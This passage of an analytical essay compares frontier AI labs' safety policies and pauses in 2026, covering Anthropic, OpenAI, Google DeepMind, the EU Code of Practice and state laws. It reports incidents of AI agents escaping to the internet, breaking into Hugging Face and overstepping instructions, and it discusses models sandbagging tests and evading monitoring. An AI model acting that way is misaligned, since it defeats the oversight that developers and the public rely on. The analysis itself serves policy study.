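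The timing of version 3.0 supports both sides. Anthropic changed its policy before it reached the higher levels, which is more honest than waiting until a model had crossed one. But under version 2.1, the ability to dramatically accelerate progress was one of the capabilities that required safeguards beyond ASL-3. In November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. The two versions define the threshold differently, so nobody can say for certain that the old policy would have stopped the company, but Anthropic would at least have had to address whether it did.

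Critics also complained that people had relied on the promise. One recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Others said that people had chosen careers partly because of the policy. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans as a result. He added that his own writing had discussed escape clauses.

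He has a point about the lack of documented cases, although people seldom record why they took a job. The company's own statement in *Responsible Capability Scaling* counts heavily against him on whether Anthropic made the promise, because it describes the pause as a commitment and the policy as unilateral. The drafters' test also has a weakness. It is based on what the promiser would regret, but a lab may be glad to be free of a promise in exactly those scenarios where the people who relied on it are worst off.

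Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Critics found it astonishing that long discussions of the new policy hardly mentioned these interests. They matter because the whole case for flexibility depends on trusting the judgement of the people who are left free. They don't make the argument wrong, and the problem of rivals would exist even if everyone at Anthropic worked for nothing. Anthropic seems to accept that such interests matter, since it bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company or a family relationship with anyone there, a rule that would exclude Karnofsky.

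The dispute reached a wider public on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the end of its unilateral commitment to pause. Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker signed, along with both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. The signers are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and their signatures are weak evidence about how dangerous a model is. But the statement does show that a company can face public criticism for rewriting its promises, even nine months later.

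### Amodei's essays and the return of the pause

Several critics raised another objection to Karnofsky's political argument. They said Anthropic treated the lack of political will as outside its control, when its own leaders had helped create it by describing a pause as hopeless. If competition was forcing the company to abandon good safeguards, they argued, it should have said so as loudly as it could.

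During 2026 the company moved some way towards this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic argued that a pause would need agreement among several well-resourced labs, with rules on what would start and end it and who would oversee it. In September, Amodei's first essay on pacing the frontier called not only for embedded evaluators but also for democratic governments and industry to govern the speed of AI together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

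The second essay, on November 30, set out principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside them. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance, and provide a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei considered two ways of slowing development. Governments could limit the computing power that labs use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of new models until the matching safeguards were ready. He was open to both but preferred the second, because it rewards labs for making their technology safer.

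That second method is the if-then commitment of 2023, except that a government agency would decide when a pause was due and no lab could rewrite the rule. Amodei's proposal is therefore consistent with Karnofsky's view that the old promise had the right content but that companies were the wrong party to make it. Amodei also concedes much of what the critics said, since companies would no longer make the decision.

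Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This is only partly true in the running example, where the lab's choice of policy changes the score in every scenario, but the lab doesn't choose the scenario. Good choices make the risk small if alignment is easy or intermediate, but much less so if it is hard. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes Amodei for having to assume that excellent operations and moderate caution will be enough, and for asserting this more than arguing for it.

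Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This commitment depends on the company's own belief, which outsiders can't observe. In the Hard scenario, the tests that might lead the company to that belief would keep showing no problems.

### What Anthropic delayed

News reports on November 30 differed on what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson opened with a six-week pause in the release of the latest model, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. In the essay, Amodei applies the six weeks to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the paragraph in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed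 a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve the model's alignment. According to Amodei, no safety incident had prompted the decision.

In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse. It had also held back one frontier model from full use by its own staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic therefore delayed training, release and internal use for different reasons, and the six weeks apply only to training. Pretraining of the next model may begin in January, and the finished model will come later.

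Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capability leads, from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in the preceding months. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the trial 14-day wait before a new model helps to build later ones might get longer. The transfer of staff may do more to make the next model safer than either delay, because it is harder to reverse and doesn't end in January.

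Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But if Lifland is right that such a delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, critics and defenders should both hesitate to count the full six weeks as protection or as a sacrifice.

### A slowdown without a promise

Karnofsky's side can point out that Anthropic slowed down when no rule required it to. Since April 2026 the policy had explicitly left the company free to pause in any circumstances, and it used that freedom. It slowed down because its safeguards weren't ready for the next model, which is much the same reason it would have had under the old policy. On this view, a lab with good judgement doesn't need to bind itself in advance.

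A company could refuse to promise a halt and still choose a delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% if a rival does. Stopping would then lower the chance by 20 points. A short delay with a 10% chance of handing the lead to the rival would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success when Anthropic kept the lead by more than about 2.2 points, to 82.2%. A delay with a 50% chance of losing the lead would have to raise that figure to 100% just to break even. The calculation depends on Anthropic's belief that it is the safer builder, and its rivals probably believe the same about themselves.

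Critics can draw the opposite lesson from the same events. Anthropic warned against pausing alone in February, but in November it delayed its own training while asking Congress to slow everyone down. It had evidently concluded that the benefits of a limited pause by one lab could outweigh the drawbacks. A promise to delay training until security and alignment met a set standard would have placed no extra burden on the company in this case, because it delayed training voluntarily.

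Rivals' behaviour weakens that lesson a little. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet. On the day Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic may have found it easier to wait because its closest competitor had lost time too. If so, November shows how the company acts when a delay does it fairly little harm, but the old promise was meant for times when a delay would harm it more.

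Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up, either. Another commenter asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third thought someone inside would expose a fake pause. The evaluators from METR and elsewhere who now work inside Anthropic could check this, if the company lets them publish their findings.

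One voluntary delay is thus weak evidence about how Anthropic would behave under greater pressure. It refutes the claims that the company would never slow down without a binding rule and that a lab in a close race can't wait at all. But it is little help in predicting what a lab would do once it no longer wanted to keep its promise, which is the situation promises are made for. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A longer delay would be stronger evidence if a rival had meanwhile taken the lead.

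## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

OpenAI slowed its training twice before Anthropic delayed its own in November 2026. A written policy explains much of the first slowdown but hardly any of the second.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's scaling policy, covers three main threat areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

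OpenAI may deploy a High model only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of company leaders advises on which safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's top management can reject the advice. A board committee oversees those decisions.

OpenAI's policy applies satisficing to one threat at a time. It sets a standard that safeguards must meet, without requiring anyone to estimate how likely alignment is to be hard or to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Rivals matter only under the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer goes ahead without comparable ones. But OpenAI didn't quantify "sufficiently", so its leaders decide what meets the standard.

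The thresholds can also be much further away than they sound. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that OpenAI achieves a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace. The two companies use different baselines, but a lab progressing at 1.9 times its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, would be close to Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI would also count a superhuman AI research scientist as Critical, which could trigger the rule sooner.

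The thresholds measure what a model can do, so they can still work when nobody can see that the model is misaligned. In the Hard scenario, a dangerous model will cross them if it shows its full ability, but may not if it deliberately underperforms in tests. OpenAI listed such underperformance, and attempts by a model to undermine its safeguards, as subjects for research, but set no thresholds for them. The policy therefore covers the Easy and Intermediate scenarios fairly well and Hard only in part.

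### Why OpenAI slowed down in August

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. A model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. The next day, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

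A wider slowdown followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to Astra and to a July incident in which its models, during testing, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

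Accounts of what the policy required differ slightly. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it obliged OpenAI to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. Fortune (2026) reported that it committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold. Either way, OpenAI restricted Astra under a written rule. The rule didn't specify two weeks, though, and the pause covered more than Astra. OpenAI described that part as time it "wanted to take", and it didn't cite the policy when explaining why it had suspended some research work immediately after the Hugging Face incident.

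OpenAI acted without proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, which put the burden of proof on itself, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. But OpenAI gave up much more than Anthropic did. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitored. A larger sacrifice needs a higher probability of danger to justify it, and we can't tell from the phrase "cannot rule out" how probable OpenAI thought the danger was.

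Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one. Two labs with similar policies can respond differently to the same month's news because each judges its own safeguards.

### The September pause

On September 20, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the public internet. In its safety case for the run, an argument that the risk was acceptable, the company had assumed that this could not happen. OpenAI stopped the run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had verified the fix and tested its systems further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

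The wider halt came hours after another disclosure, that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Public pressure may have influenced the timing, but OpenAI itself attributed the halt to the failed assumption. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

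OpenAI cited no rule when it explained the decision. The Preparedness Framework might still have required a halt if the models counted as Critical and the failure showed that their safeguards were inadequate, but OpenAI didn't make that argument. Its decision closely resembles Strict, but its published policy is closer to Trigger, because the demanding requirements begin only when a model reaches a threshold.

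The company was similarly cautious on September 28, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Jain called the bar extremely high, but outsiders cannot check where it is.

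Like Anthropic's delay in November, the September pause followed no stated rule, so rivals and the public had little to plan around. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, had welcomed the earlier slowdown as a first step but told Fortune (2026) that "we need predictable, verifiable pacing".

### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI published a more general rule during the pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that a lab should have to complete structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to industries where failures can kill, and say that the argument has to be well organised and able to withstand criticism. OpenAI treats matching the rigour of safety cases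 in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review of a training run's safety case should work. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The executive in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case in performance reviews. The lab should also have a plan ready to pause every run that relies on the safety case if a new problem undermines it.

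That last provision would have covered the events of September 20. It also fits the wider pause, which began about three days before OpenAI published the guidelines. The company was still putting them into practice at the time.

The vetoes make the decision depend on the most worried reviewer. Suppose three reviewers put the probability of Hard at 10%, 30% and 50%, with Easy and Intermediate in their usual ratio, and each requires an expected value of at least 60 before agreeing to Trigger. They estimate its value at 76.9, 63.2 and 49.4. The average is 63.2, so a lab that averaged their views would go ahead, but the third reviewer's veto stops it. This resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with the reviewers' probability estimates as the set of probabilities. It protects the lab only if the reviewers disagree, and three executives who have worked on the same model and own shares in the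 company may hold similar views.

A safety case also depends on its assumptions. If an argument needs ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, there is only a 60% chance that all ten are true. One false assumption needn't lead to disaster, since a lab can have several layers of protection, but September showed that the argument can fail even when the paperwork is in order. For this reason, the dissent is probably the most useful part of the guidelines. The guidelines also suit the Hard scenario better than the older thresholds do, because the safety case should cover whether a model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.

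In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. This better suits a world where staff may use a dangerous model for months before anyone outside the company sees it. The document still gives no numerical threshold for "acceptable".

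### A limit for every lab

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed rules that would bind OpenAI's competitors too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible, which they see as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think competition between companies drives progress and stops any one company from gaining too much power, but that a company's or country's interest in winning is only part of what matters.

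Under the proposal, the limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities would evolve, and a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by combining perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with other tests. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the next word is about the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

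According to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor the model, but it has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass. OpenAI also argues that a lab that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals, and cites its own pause as an example.

In the running example, shared rules would raise Strict's score in Hard from 10 to 40 because the lab would no longer be racing. The proposed check on monitoring also has an advantage in Hard, since it can show that a failure would have gone unseen, while a behavioural test can show only that nobody saw one.

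Perplexity is a weaker choice for setting the thresholds because it mainly measures what a model learns in pretraining. Both of OpenAI's pauses involved later stages, where a lab could make a model much more dangerous with little improvement in how it predicts ordinary text. The lab would have to rely on the other tests to detect that change.

The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair, because a limit that can always be raised, at thresholds nobody has named, doesn't yet rule anything out. The politics are also difficult. In September, after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, Donald Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

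### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It centres on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no extra precautions. They cover help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, and AI that speeds up or automates AI research. A model reaches one of the research levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost as the team.

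The company runs early-warning tests so that it can prepare before a model reaches one of these levels. When a model reaches a level, the developers strengthen its safeguards and write a safety case showing that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body has to approve the case before the model becomes generally available. For the research levels, large-scale use inside Google also requires a safety case. This makes sense because a model that automates research could do a good deal of damage even if no customer ever uses it.

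A lab under this policy behaves like Trigger until a model reaches a critical level and more like Strict afterwards. The standard is again a minimum that isn't quantified. The company makes an expected-value judgement earlier, when it sets the critical levels for misuse according to how much extra harm it should expect from a model. Once a model has crossed the threshold, the company has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but doesn't have to calculate whether the model's benefits outweigh it.

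Google DeepMind treats misaligned models more tentatively. It describes levels of reasoning at which a model might undermine human control, and suggests automated monitoring for the lower one. For a model whose reasoning people can no longer monitor, it says that suitable safeguards are still being researched, which describes Hard honestly but doesn't provide a plan for it.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations did the same. It recommended a level of security for each capability threshold but did not promise to reach those levels alone. Anthropic reorganised its policy along similar lines a year later and drew far more criticism, probably because it had originally promised more.

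### Europe's test of acceptable risk

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning society-wide dangers. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules for these models.

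Signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. For each one, the company defines measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and explains which tiers it will accept and why. It then checks the model against these tiers, and may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again.

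This makes satisficing close to a legal obligation. A lab can't excuse an unacceptable risk of losing control by pointing to a model's medical benefits, as it could under a pure expected-value rule. The lab also has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than it expects. An info-gap analysis could show how large a margin each policy has.

But the company chooses the tiers. A lab that wanted to follow Trigger could define a risk as acceptable whenever its test scores stay below a certain level, and in Hard they would. The Code makes this harder, because signatories generally have to bring in independent evaluators and must send their framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can question it. Regulators can also compare companies' tiers and ask why they differ. But nobody will know how low the legal minimum is until regulators reject a company's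 criteria as too weak.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to TensorFeed, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model escaping its developer's control.

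The law sets no limit on this risk. In the running example, a lab could comply by adopting Proceed and describing its present safeguards accurately. It could also comply by adopting Strict. The state's attorney general can enforce whichever policy the lab publishes, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

The law makes conditional promises more credible. A lab that writes "we will follow Strict if our rivals do" into its framework now breaks the law if its rivals follow Strict and it doesn't. The effect is limited, because a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the law's threshold. The lab can also rewrite the promise. It has to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission, and the change can take effect immediately.

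Requiring a lab to follow its own policy can encourage weaker policies, since a lab that promises less has fewer commitments it could break. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The new framework's processes apply to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade human oversight.

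There may be a good reason for the split, since laws use their own definitions and regulators need a document that matches them. But it could leave the more demanding promises outside what a state can enforce. Both of OpenAI's pauses concerned models in training, the stage the legal document covers least. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lab that openly ignored its other policy might still be breaking the law. No court has settled how far that prohibition extends.

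New York nearly set a minimum safety standard with its RAISE Act. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill much closer to California's law. When the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee them, and repeat violations can bring fines of up to $3 million.

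The "unreasonable risk" standard would have been vague, and judges would have had to interpret it for a technology that experts disagree about. But it would have let someone outside the company decide that a published policy was too weak. Under the version that became law, New York can punish a lab for breaking its own policy but can't require a better one.

OpenAI has asked for more than either state provides. In a policy statement, it called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Independent assessment matters most for the commitments in the table below that depend on the word "acceptable", because the company decides what "acceptable" means in nearly all of them.

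| Commitment | What counts as acceptable | Probabilities, benefits and rivals | Closest decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before version 3.0 | Risk from its own models below a limit without a number | Exceptions for careless rivals | Satisficing |
| Anthropic, since version 3.0 | Benefits justify the risks, above a minimum set of safeguards | All three, with probabilities mostly in words | Expected value above a floor |
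| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" each risk | Rivals, through one clause | Satisficing, one threat at a time |
| OpenAI, September guidelines | A safety case that no senior reviewer vetoes | Each reviewer's own estimate of the risk | Lowest expected value across a range of probabilities |
| OpenAI, November proposal | Sufficient safeguards at each shared threshold | Rivals, who would follow the same rules | Satisficing, if others agree |
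| Google DeepMind | A safety case that a governance body approves | Expected harm sets the thresholds; rivals may affect adoption | Satisficing |
| EU Code of Practice | Every systemic risk passes the company's own criteria, with a margin | Probabilities optional | Satisficing, with a margin like info-gap's |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Whatever the published framework allows | Left to the company | None |
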